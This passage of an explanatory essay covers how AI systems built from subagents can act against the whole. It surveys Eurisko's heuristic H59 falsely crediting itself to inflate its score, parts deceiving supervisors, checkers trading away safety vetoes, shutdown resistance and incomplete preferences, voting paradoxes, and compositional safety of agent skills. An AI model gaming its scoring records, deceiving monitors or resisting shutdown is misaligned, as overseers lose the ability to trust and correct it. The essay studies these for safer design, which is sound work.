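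Demski and Garrabrant use a toy problem to show why testing may not reveal such a part. A program must print only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Some programs of length L print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Let BB(L) be the largest number of 1s that any of them prints before its first 0. To be certain that an unknown program of that length will never print a 0, an observer would have to see it print more than BB(L) 1s, and BB(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging this number over all programs of length L doesn't solve the problem, because the number of programs grows only exponentially.

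This result concerns certainty about arbitrary programs that one can only watch. A supervisor that can block a 0 before it takes effect doesn't need to trust the program. The argument therefore matters most for harms that no list of acts to block could cover, such as bad advice or a subtly flawed design.

Demski and Garrabrant also warn against designs that work only while the parts are about equally capable. In their example, one subsystem forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well its actions are going. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first may be easier than succeeding. They admit that treating the two as separate agents is not very realistic, but they still advise against relying on an agent to outsmart its own parts unless there is a strong reason to think it always can.

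### Do parts need long-term goals to cause trouble?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to an earlier version of this argument in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (2018). He said it seems to assume that subagents have long-term goals, which would bring them into competition. A part could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or using only normal strategies. For example, when Shah writes a post, he aims only to make it good and rarely thinks about his wider goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word or try to perfect every sentence.

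Neither author answered Shah in the comments, but *Embedded Agency* contains a partial reply. It discusses avoiding agents by searching over ways to make stairs instead of creating something that cares about stairs. The worry is that a powerful search will produce agents anyway, because acting like an agent helps with so many objectives. The reply is only partial because Shah accepts that the parts may be agents and doubts only that their goals must be unlimited.

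If the system imposes the limit, for example by shutting a process down after an hour, the limit holds whatever the process aims at. If the limit exists only in the part's own aims, the search has to find a part with the right aims, and it may instead find one that merely behaved modestly during the tests. Shah's objection shows that dangerous subagents are not inevitable, but not how to make a search produce harmless ones.

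Another reader asked how the belief-forming subsystem could be too strong. Garrabrant replied that, in the extreme case, it might gain control over the world and destroy whatever was surprising, since that would make its predictions more accurate. He called this scenario "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction. The example is better read as an illustration of an unsolved problem than as a forecast.

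A commenter called nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models at work, argued that a narrow output can make even a very capable part safe. One of his models only chooses which items to show a user, and he wrote that not much could go wrong if a superhuman AI took its place. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, replied that the problem is that a part can't be given the full objective, however clever or stupid it is. In his example, a self-driving car doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour would injure or kill them. A part whose only goal is accurate beliefs would have a reason to hit someone to find out. The two arguments are compatible because a narrow output limits the damage a part can do but doesn't give it the right goal.

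### The rule that took credit for others' work

A part can work against the whole without having any goals, as happened in Eurisko, an early AI program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University. Eurisko discovered new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won a national war-game tournament, mostly by finding loopholes in the game's rules. One of its heuristics also exploited a loophole in Eurisko itself.

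Every concept and heuristic in Eurisko had a score, called Worth, of up to 1,000. Lenat's *EURISKO* reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached 999. Lenat could not see what it was doing so well. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In the version in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the heuristic looked for the concepts with the highest Worth and entered its name as their creator.

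Eurisko kept records of where its ideas came from. In Lenat's log of a March 1981 run, for instance, tasks carry the label "CreditTo" and the name of a heuristic. Such records can help a program learn which of its heuristics are productive. Eurisko chose heuristics with higher Worth, other things being equal, so a good record also gave a heuristic more chances to act. H59's rise suggests that Eurisko raised the Worth of any heuristic listed as a discoverer without checking what it had contributed. The heuristics could edit the records that Eurisko used to judge them, and adding a name took no effort.

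Eurisko created heuristics and favoured those with high scores, and a heuristic could get a high score by changing the records as well as by making discoveries. H59 got its high score without planning to deceive anyone. The case therefore supports Demski and Garrabrant's point about searching with a proxy, and Shah's objection does not apply to it. But it is not an example of a treacherous turn, because H59 did nothing to conceal itself and its high score drew Lenat's attention.

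Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard written there. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. Eurisko also produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck Eurisko deleted it among the first.

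### Making parts pay for the chance to act

Protected records stop a part from forging credit, but the system still has to work out which parts deserve it. If a success takes many steps, the last part to act seems responsible, and the parts that made its action possible may seem useless.

One solution is an internal market. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes a system of simple rules that respond to messages and post new ones. Each rule has a strength, s, which works like money. When a message meets a rule's conditions, the rule bids

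b = c × r × s,

where r measures how specific its conditions are and c is a constant such as 1/8. The highest bidders act, and each pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. Rewards from outside go to the rules that are active at the time. Credit therefore passes back along the chain, but only one step per repetition, so it takes about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps before the reward. A rule that stays active throughout a task, such as "going home", can shorten this by linking the end of the task to its beginning.

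Holland considers a parasite, a rule that posts the right message without doing the work that should come before it. The next rule often cannot act, because the world is not in the state it needs. The parasite then loses the strength it bid and gets none back, so it gradually weakens. Holland sets aside the case where the parasite and a useful rule act at the same time. But the system splits a rule's bid equally among the rules whose messages triggered it, so the parasite would then get the same share as the useful rule.

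*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) avoids this problem by letting only one part act at a time. Its system, Hayek, auctions control of the whole task. Each part works out what it would do next, estimates the value of the result, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and then collects any outside reward and the next winner's bid. Parts that make money create mutated copies of themselves, and the system removes parts whose money falls below their starting capital.

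Suppose a task takes three steps: clearing away wrong blocks, stacking the right ones and declaring the task finished. The reward for finishing is 100. The clearer bids 40, the stacker 60 and the finisher 90. A fourth part, the idler, does nothing. To get a turn after the stacker, it has to outbid the finisher, so it bids 91.

| Part | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clearer** | 40 | 60 | 20 |
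| **Stacker** | 60 | 91 | 31 |
| **Idler** | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| **Finisher** | 90 | 100 | 10 |

The idler changed nothing, so the finisher still bids only 90, and the idler loses 1 each time. Even if it won a tie at 90, it would still lose a little, because Hayek charges every part a small tax for computing. Unlike the fines in the market experiment, this loss doesn't depend on a supervisor detecting the idler.

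The idler loses only if trades conserve money. If the system created new money to give every winner a bonus of 5, the idler would gain 4. Once it had control, it would be paying itself, so it could keep outbidding the others at no cost and collect the bonus each time without ever finishing the task. Baum and Durdanovic report that whenever money entered in such ways, sometimes through bugs, Hayek immediately learned to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the real problems. If too much money leaked out through taxes, the economy collapsed.

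Parts also need property rights, meaning that the winner alone controls the task and its rewards until it sells them. If the idler could be active at the end and take half the reward, the finisher would pay 90 and receive 50. It would have to bid less than 50 to survive, and the stacker, which pays 60, would then lose money too. The owner must also be able to refuse a bad offer, which it does in Hayek by outbidding the others. Baum and Durdanovic name Eurisko as one system without such rights, where the heuristic H59 could take a share of the credit for a discovery without paying anyone.

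### What Hayek learned, and what it leaves open

In its main test, Hayek had to copy a stack of coloured blocks, using three other stacks. It received a reward only if it signalled that it had finished and the copy was correct. Hayek started from random programs and evolved a thousand or more parts, most of which fell into the same three roles as in the example above. In its best run, it had a built-in function that counted the correct blocks, and it solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks, often using hundreds of parts in sequence. Without the function, it managed stacks of about 50 blocks. The other methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried managed at most eight blocks, even with the function. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an earlier version that could solve stacks of any size but needed rewards for partial progress.

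Hayek did less well on other puzzles. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by chance. In Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a blocked car, it solved 15 of the 40 commercial problems across all its runs, but no more than nine in any single run.

The comparison with other methods is not entirely fair, since Baum and Durdanovic developed Hayek and also tuned the other methods themselves. The runs in which they changed Hayek's own rules are more relevant to control. In one set, they picked the winner at random, giving higher bids better odds, and changed nothing else, so an owner could lose the task to a low bid. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. This is good evidence that property rights mattered for these puzzles.

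It is less clear that such a market would restrain more capable parts. Hayek's parts could only look at blocks, move them and declare the task finished, so none could alter the accounts as H59 altered Eurisko's records. A market therefore still needs some protected code.

It also punishes deception slowly. Suppose a part ruins the task but makes it look promising, so the finisher still pays 90 for it and then earns nothing. The deceiver profits until the finisher runs out of money or is replaced by a better judge. This correction works well enough over thousands of attempts at a puzzle, but it offers little protection against a part that deceives the others only once, when it can do the most damage.

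Even a perfect market would align the parts only with the reward. If that reward is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, the parts that cooperate to exploit it will profit most.

Bidding can also go wrong when parts try to pay less than something is worth to them. Suppose the two buyers bid for a single permit to purchase. A has an offer worth 40 points and B has one worth 60. If the winner pays its own bid, B may bid only 35 to save points, and A may win with the worse offer. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Michael Chang and colleagues, 2020) instead used auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. B can then safely bid 60, because it will pay only A's bid of 40. Bidding less wouldn't lower that price but could lose B the permit, and bidding more could only make B overpay.

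In a chain of parts, charging the winner the second-highest bid creates a new problem. That bid may be well below what the task is worth to the winner, so the price no longer reflects how useful the earlier parts' work was. Chang and colleagues dealt with this by including copies of each part. Two identical parts should value the task equally, which brings the second-highest bid up to the highest. They proved that the best solution for the whole is then an equilibrium, in which no part can do better by changing only its own bids. But the parts may not learn to reach this equilibrium, and they could still collude. If A agreed to bid nothing, for example, B would get the permit for nothing and could share the savings with A.

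There is only one permit and a purchase uses it up, so the limit is built in. The auction only decides who gets the permit, which lets the buyers' own information influence that choice without putting the rule at risk.

### Managing parts or trusting them

Markets and supervisors are both ways to manage parts that may act against the whole if they can gain by it. Another approach is to select trustworthy parts and manage them less closely. Suppose the system sends one part, A, to buy a coffee machine and then decides that a kettle would do. A should stop, and should not try to prevent the change of plan. Close management makes A stop by restricting what it can consider, monitoring it and keeping the ability to shut it down. If A is trustworthy, it would stop because it is honest and accepts correction.

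The argument for trust is that close management makes parts weaker. A restriction meant to block a few bad ideas usually blocks many useful ones too, and a part that is often restricted cannot rely on its own plans. If so, systems that manage their parts closely may lose out to systems that don't, which would pressure everyone to loosen control. Restrictions can reduce how much an agent gets done. Ray's gate blocked most of an agent's calls, and the agent completed fewer tasks as a result. But that gate had to make difficult judgments. A narrow rule may interfere very little, as when the supervisor blocks only the second order.

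The case for trust otherwise rests mainly on informal observation. This has not established that trusted parts perform better under comparable conditions, or that they stay trustworthy as they learn and their circumstances change. It also does not explain how to recognise trustworthy parts. Selecting parts that appear honest is itself a search that uses appearance as a proxy, and a part that behaves well only to be selected would pass the same tests as an honest one. Lenat could discover what H59, a single heuristic, was doing by watching it work step by step. Selecting for trust would require a comparable way to examine far more complex parts.

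## Can every part have a say without the whole contradicting itself?

Parts that are honest and share a goal can still disagree about the facts. If the system lets each of them vote, it may reach conclusions that contradict one another. If an operator then tells the system to act on its conclusions, that instruction doesn't determine what it should do.

Suppose a third component, C, joins the buyers A and B. They vote on whether the supplier is reliable, whether the price is fair, and whether to buy. All three accept that the system should buy if and only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair.

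| | Reliable? | Fair price? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | yes | yes | yes |
| **B** | yes | no | no |
| **C** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each component's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. A and B form the majority on reliability, and A and C form the majority on price. Only A belongs to both, so only A votes to buy.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) credits the discovery of this problem to legal scholars who studied courts with several judges. In one of its examples, even a unanimous vote conflicts with the majority's views. Three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the cost is bearable. But each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the device.

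### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They call a set of judgments rational if it accepts each proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and includes everything on the list that follows from what it accepts. They then place three conditions on the rule that combines the members' judgments:

- *universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of rational individual judgments;
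- *anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments;
- *systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule for two or more members can meet all three conditions and always give the group rational judgments.

The table contains most of the proof, if "buy" means "reliable and fair". Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters counts. "Reliable", "fair" and "don't buy" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all of them or none. Accepting all of them is a contradiction. If the rule accepts none, it must accept "buy" and reject "reliable", because it has to take a side on each question. That is also a contradiction, because "buy" implies "reliable".

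For larger odd-numbered groups, we can add members in pairs, one who agrees with A and one who answers no to everything. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the argument still works. In an even-numbered group, members may split equally over whether to buy, and the rule then has to accept both answers or neither.

A designer therefore has to give something up. One option is to give up systematicity by having the components vote only on reliability and price, and deriving the decision from the results. The system then buys, whereas it wouldn't if they voted only on whether to buy. The components' opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the procedure determines the outcome. Voting on the reasons also gives B an incentive to lie, because B thinks the purchase is a mistake and can stop it by voting that the supplier is unreliable.

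Giving up anonymity means letting one component decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict, as when an orchestrator makes the final decision. The whole is then as consistent as the orchestrator, but the other parts have less of a say.

The system could also leave some questions open. List and Pettit report that with k questions, the accepted answers never conflict if each needs support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members. With three questions, each accepted answer has the support of more than two thirds of the members, so fewer than a third reject it. At least one member therefore accepts all three answers, and that member's answers are consistent. For A, B and C, this threshold requires all three to agree, and they don't on any question. Leaving questions open is acceptable if the system has a safe default, such as waiting, but not if it has to act.

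Majority voting works when an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose judgments are consistent. A, B and C cannot be lined up this way. Discussion may bring members' views closer to this pattern, but a designer cannot count on it. The remaining options are to let the group contradict itself or ignore what its judgments imply, and List and Pettit consider neither a usable guide to action.

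The problem also arises when a group decides one question at a time. If A, B and C first vote not to buy and then vote that the supplier is reliable, they must call the price unfair to stay consistent, although two of them think it is fair. If they vote on reliability and price first, they must buy to stay consistent. An operator or component that controls the order of the questions can therefore steer the result.

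### Protected choices and unanimous wishes

A designer might avoid some of these votes by letting each part decide its own affairs. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that this can conflict with the apparently harmless principle that the group should prefer one outcome to another if every member does.

Under the rule of at most one purchase, the two buyers have three possible outcomes. Suppose they rank them as follows:

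| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | B buys | A buys | nobody buys |
| **B** | nobody buys | B buys | A buys |

A wants the item and expects B to get a better price. B would rather save the money, but would sooner make the purchase than leave it to A. The designer lets each buyer decide between buying and nobody buying. A's decision puts "A buys" above "nobody buys", and B's puts "nobody buys" above "B buys". Both buyers rank "B buys" above "A buys", so the system does too. Its ranking is now

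B buys > A buys > nobody buys > B buys.

Every outcome has another ranked above it. If the system acted on this ranking, A would place an order, both would agree to transfer it to B, B would cancel it, and A would order again. If each change incurred a small fee, the loop would use up the budget even though neither buyer had exceeded its rights.

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) extends Sen's result from preferences to judgments. The extended result applies when the propositions are *connected*, which roughly means that for any two of them, some answer to one can conflict with some answer to the other, given further propositions that are compatible with each answer separately. No rule for combining members' judgments can then work for every combination of rational judgments, let two members each settle one proposition, accept whatever all members accept,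 and always be consistent. The same is true if two separate subgroups have these rights instead of two members. If the whole must judge every proposition, it is true even if each of the two members can only veto a proposition.

This matters for teams of specialists, because expertise is a common reason to let a part decide. In Dietrich and List's example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon emissions are above a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming. The first half believe that emissions are above the threshold but that this won't cause warming. The second half believe that emissions above the threshold would cause warming, but that emissions are below it. If the committee defers to each half on its speciality, it accepts that emissions are above the threshold and that this causes warming, even though every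 member predicts that there will be no warming.

In this case it seems better to overrule the unanimous view. Each half rejects warming because of a belief about the other half's speciality, so their agreement is weak evidence. That reasoning does not apply to every case. Dietrich and List point out that which principle leads to the truth more often depends on how competent the members are and whether their judgments are independent. When the protected choices concern a member's own affairs rather than facts, the designer has to decide which principle matters more.

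If at least one member always accepts the specialists' findings, the system can simply adopt all of that member's judgments. These match every specialist's findings, and they cannot contradict a unanimous view because the member shares it. An orchestrator could be this member. It could take "emissions are too high" from one specialist and "high emissions cause warming" from another, and draw the conclusion itself, as long as it never overruled the specialists on their own questions. Dietrich and List also show that the conflict disappears if the specialities have no logical bearing on one another, but few tasks can be divided this way.

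### Committees with vetoes

A system with a circular ranking can waste its resources going round the circle. Coherence theorems suggest a remedy by showing that, under various assumptions, an agent that never wastes resources this way must act as if it maximised a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a single score. Such an agent would also be easier to direct, since an operator who knew this function could predict how the agent would respond to an offer.

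John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that avoids the circle without having a utility function. It can change its pizza only if every member agrees. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other cares only about getting mushrooms. The committee therefore refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse, so nobody can take its money by leading it through a circle of trades.

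The committee is not indifferent between the two pizzas, because an indifferent agent would accept a penny to switch in either direction and the committee would refuse. No single score can describe this, because equal scores would imply indifference and unequal scores would imply a willingness to switch in one direction.

Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences that don't run in circles, as long as the number of outcomes is finite. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a change if no member's utility falls. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. A financial market behaves similarly. How wealth is divided among its traders depends on what happened before, so the market may respond differently to the same prices.

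An operator can direct such a committee only with the consent of every member whose utility is at stake. What the committee will accept also depends on what it already has. A committee with a plain cheese pizza would accept either topping, and if it can choose between them, its preferences don't determine which it takes. If someone offers mushroom first, the committee takes it and will then refuse to swap it for pepperoni. An operator can therefore steer the committee by choosing the order of offers, but may be unable to reverse the result.

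A commenter on the post argued that the group's behavior comes entirely from the requirement of unanimity and not from the subagents. For example, if the mushroom lover can retaliate by stripping the pepperoni off any pizza without mushrooms, the same two members behave quite differently. The commenter added that if subagents with suitable rules can produce any pattern of preferences, describing a system as subagents might explain nothing. Wentworth agreed that the structure accounts for most of the behavior. A designer who wants to predict what the whole system will do therefore needs to know how the parts' choices combine as well as what each part prefers.

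### Trading vetoes away

Four years later, Wentworth and a co-author, in *Why Not Subagents?*, retracted part of the argument. The committee can do better by its members' own standards if they make contracts with each other. Suppose that John and David must agree on a pizza and have these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **John** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
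| **David** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes.

For example, suppose they start with mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy the rest of the time, and then receive whichever of those two offers applies. With the vetoes, they never trade, and average utility is 1.25 for John and 2.5 for David. If both give up their vetoes, John's average rises to 2.5 but David's falls to 2.25, so David refuses the deal. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David has only a one-in-three chance of giving up his veto. They then end up with anchovy three quarters of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other quarter. This gives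 John an average of 1.5 and David 2.75, which is better for both than keeping the vetoes.

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that members will keep making such deals until none are left, and that the committee will then act as if it had one utility function. The argument assumes that members can make binding contracts, that bargaining doesn't break down, and that they agree on how likely each offer is. It also assumes that members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign contracts. The paper acknowledges that this is odd, though it could make sense if a designer or a training process did the planning.

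Elliott Thornley proposed keeping AI systems correctable by giving an agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between shutting down early and late and no reason to resist or seek shutdown. That safeguard may not last if deals between an agent's "members" tend to complete its preferences. Defenders reply that a single agent can avoid every plan that is worse by its own standards without completing its preferences. The argument from deals is more convincing for separate agents that can bargain than for one agent whose "members" are only a way of describing its preferences.

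The parts of a team may trade away vetoes that the designer intended as safeguards. Suppose every purchase needs approval from both a budget checker and a security checker. If each cares more about some purchases than others, the budget checker could stop objecting to expensive purchases in return for the security checker approving some risky ones. The team would become more coherent and easier to predict, but it would no longer have two independent checks. A designer can reduce this risk by scoring each checker only on its own task and preventing them from making deals about approvals.

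### The search for a general theory

These results use different mathematical objects for judgments, rankings and utilities. Kulveit wants a theory of agents made of other agents, and wants it to describe the parts and the whole with the same type of object. A theory that treats workers as agents but their company as only a contract would not qualify. It should let different levels hold different beliefs, and let one level have goals about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit would also like the theory to express whether a larger agent is kind to its parts. For example, he observes that some people suppress their conflicting drives, while others look for arrangements that suit all of them.

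Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a good deal about conflict and cooperation but had no common mathematics for them. He hopes for a similar breakthrough in describing agents made of other agents. He finds one existing approach, *active inference*, appealing because it is an attempt to express everything about an agent, including what it wants, as a kind of belief.

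A review of Kulveit's post offers a toy test of intent, which a decision passes if some set of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. The test meets the requirement of a single type of object because it treats any group of agents as one decision-maker and everyone else as part of its surroundings. It is easy to pass, since one can usually invent a goal that favours whatever a group did. An operator needs to know whether the same goal would also explain the group's next decision, and a test of one decision cannot show that. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and said a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

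The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo prefers to call such agents *coalitional* because he wants a theory that is scale-free, meaning that the same description applies at every level. He points out that a hierarchical theory could have three layers with a different role for each. Coalitions, however, divide into smaller coalitions of the same kind, as a political alliance divides into parties and the parties into factions.

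### Pooling the parts' beliefs

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) develops a theory of this kind. It represents an agent by the probabilities the agent gives to possible outcomes. As in active inference, these probabilities represent both what the agent favours and what it expects. A whole made of several agents also has such probabilities, so it is the same type of object as its parts.

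There are two standard ways to combine the probabilities P₁ and P₂ that two agents give to an outcome, using weights β₁ and β₂ that add up to one:

- the *linear* pool is the weighted average, β₁P₁ + β₂P₂;
- the *logarithmic* pool is proportional to P₁^β₁ × P₂^β₂, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one.

An outcome gets a low score in the logarithmic pool if either agent considers it very unlikely. As Lee and colleagues point out, most neural networks add up scores for each possible output and then convert the totals to probabilities. If parts of the network contribute separately to those scores, this amounts to logarithmic pooling.

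Lee and colleagues define an agent's utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the agent gave it. They chose this measure because training rewards language models for giving high log-probability to their training text. An agent benefits from joining a group if its average utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

Suppose A and B have to choose among suppliers X, Y and Z. Both favour X but disagree about the others. With equal weights, the pools are as follows:

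| | X | Y | Z | A's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A alone** | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| **B alone** | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.53 |
| **Linear pool** | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| **Logarithmic pool** | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |

A does better in the logarithmic pool than alone, and by symmetry so does B. The pool lowers the probability of each member's second choice, but it also lowers the probability of the option each likes least and raises that of their shared favourite. Both do worse in the linear pool. Lee and colleagues concentrate on the logarithmic pool because, as they prove, a linear pool can never make some members better off without making others worse off.

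They also prove that logarithmic pooling cannot benefit both of two agents with different beliefs when there are only two outcomes. Suppose A gives "buy" a probability of 90% and B gives it 60%. The pooled probability always lies between these figures, but A benefits only if it is above 90%. With three or more outcomes, everyone can sometimes gain, as in the table. But some groups of agents are incompatible, meaning that at least one agent loses no matter which positive weights the designer chooses.

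Lee and colleagues show that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its subagents loses, even if the subagents together reproduce the agent exactly. By analogy, a team may benefit from joining a project that harms its testing unit. The testing unit may then still have a reason to resist, even if the operator has satisfied the team as a whole.

The theory's measure of benefit may not capture what the parts want. A weather forecaster can predict rain without hoping for it. Training rewards a network's predictions, but this doesn't show that pieces of the network care how well their own predictions do in the combined output.

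The division into parts isn't unique either. The same paper proves that any set of non-zero probabilities can be split into any number of distinct subagents, so the mathematics alone cannot show which parts a network really contains. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the parts in their theory need not correspond to anything people could recognise or find inside a trained model.

With that caution, the theory may explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make the opposite character easier to bring out. Suppose a developer gives more weight to a helpful part but requires the model's overall behaviour to stay almost the same. If the other parts that pull in the helpful direction keep their weights, a part that pulls the other way must gain weight to cancel out the change. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed small change to the model, bringing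 out the opposed part and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful part alone.

The first result depends heavily on keeping the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. If the developer lets it change, nothing has to compensate. Both results are approximations for small changes, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as instructions for training.

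### When is a swarm an agent?

Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, present an October interview with Christian List, who proved the voting theorem, about swarms of AI agents. List considers companies and states to be literally agents, and calls them the first artificial agents people created. An agent must represent its surroundings, have goals and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A crowd moving through a square may show patterns no individual planned, but it doesn't meet these conditions.

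Sharing a budget isn't enough for the two buyers to meet these conditions. Each has its own information and aims, and a supervisor that blocks the second order doesn't give them a common goal. They would come closer if they pooled their information and chose purchases for a joint purpose. But if they pooled it by majority vote on each question, they could end up with the contradictory judgments about the supplier, price and purchase, which would be a poor basis for pursuing any goal.

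List also stresses how much groups can gain from pooling judgments. He describes Nicholas Miller's study of multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland, in which an imaginary student who gave the most common answer to each question scored much higher than the average real student. Condorcet's jury theorem helps explain why. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time. Copies of one language model may gain less, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

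Miller's success doesn't conflict with the voting theorem, because a typical exam marks each answer separately. When questions are connected, the answers also have to be consistent, and a majority can contradict itself even if it is right more often than its members on each question. A designer can therefore use votes to answer factual questions and have one component draw a consistent conclusion from the answers.

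List sees a practical use in treating a group as an agent when the group causes harm that nobody can trace to a particular person. Courts can hold a company liable and make it pay compensation even if no individual employee or director is to blame. A similar arrangement might cover harm from a swarm, but List asks how anyone would punish the swarm. Unlike a company, it may have no assets to lose, and it may break up once its task is finished. Unless the law requires a deposit or insurance before the swarm starts work, compensation would have to come from the people or companies that run it.

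## Do well-behaved parts make a well-behaved whole?

Courts may struggle to hold a swarm liable after it causes harm, so it would help to know in advance that the swarm is safe. The easiest method would be to test each agent separately. This works only if safety *composes*, meaning the whole is safe whenever every component is. Some rules do not compose. For example, each of the two buyers can keep to one purchase while the pair makes two.

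### Two safe parts and a forbidden result

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its abilities and by rules for combining them. Each rule lists some required abilities and what a system gains once it has them all. If a system starts with a set of abilities C₀, the *closure* of C₀ contains those abilities and everything the system can gain from them by applying the rules repeatedly. Each step of the calculation forms Cᵢ₊₁ by adding to Cᵢ the results of every rule whose requirements are all in Cᵢ, and the calculation ends when the set stops growing.

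In Spera's illustration, a travel-booking system starts with the abilities to understand a request and look up the customer's profile. Understanding the request unlocks searches for flights, hotels and visa rules. Profile lookup, flight search and hotel search together unlock price comparison. After five rounds, the system has all twelve abilities in the example. One of them, offering a discounted package, requires flight booking, hotel booking and insurance.

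A set of abilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera proves that two safe sets can become unsafe when combined. The proof needs only three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f, which is forbidden. For the buyers, u₁ could be A's ability to spend the whole budget, u₂ could be B's ability to do the same, and f could be overspending.

| Starting abilities | Closure | Safe? |
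|---|---|---|
| **u₁** | u₁ | yes |
| **u₂** | u₂ | yes |
| **u₁ and u₂** | u₁, u₂ and f | no |

Engineers often draw abilities as a network, in which an arrow from one ability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. Such a network cannot represent a rule with two requirements. If f requires both u₁ and u₂, an arrow from u₁ to f would be wrong, because u₁ alone does not give f. If all the rules were single arrows, anything two parts could reach together, one of them could already reach alone, so two safe parts would always make a safe pair. Spera grants that an engineer can add an artificial point for "u₁ and u₂", but the engineer must already know that the combination matters.

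Testing every pair of parts would catch this example but miss a forbidden result that needs three parts, and testing every group of three would miss one that needs four. The reliable method is to calculate the closure of everything the system has.

This is fast if the designer knows the rules. For n abilities and m rules with at most k requirements each, the time grows in proportion to n + mk. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that the rules are equivalent to a simple database language. Existing database methods can therefore update the analysis when a tool changes, and the work depends on the number of abilities affected rather than the total number.

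Listing every minimal dangerous combination is harder, because there may be too many. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and two different abilities can supply each one, there are more than a million combinations. Spera also claims that checking whether a single combination is minimal belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method. This appears to be a mistake, because one can calculate the combination's closure, then calculate it again with each ability left out in turn. A combination of ten abilities takes only 11 calculations.

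Spera also claims that each extra ability adds less when the system already has more, but this conflicts with the three-ability example. In that example, adding u₁ to an empty set gives the system one ability, but adding it to a set that contains u₂ gives it two more. Neither problem affects the theorem about safety.

Joint requirements are common in practice. Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public collections and found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of them. This figure includes harmless cases, such as an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel, so it does not measure how often combinations are dangerous. For one of the collections, Spera identified the requirements with an automatic rule and had people check only a tenth of the records.

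Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how people can gain forbidden access by combining permissions. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites McCullough's earlier result that two systems can each have *non-interference* but lose it when connected. Non-interference means that confidential activity has no effect on what outsiders can see.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often dangerous combinations occur among "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent new abilities. They took 1,520 skills from a public registry, labelled each one by which of eight abilities it had, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and defined ten dangerous combinations of these abilities. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of these combinations, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs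 of those 651 skills contained at least one.

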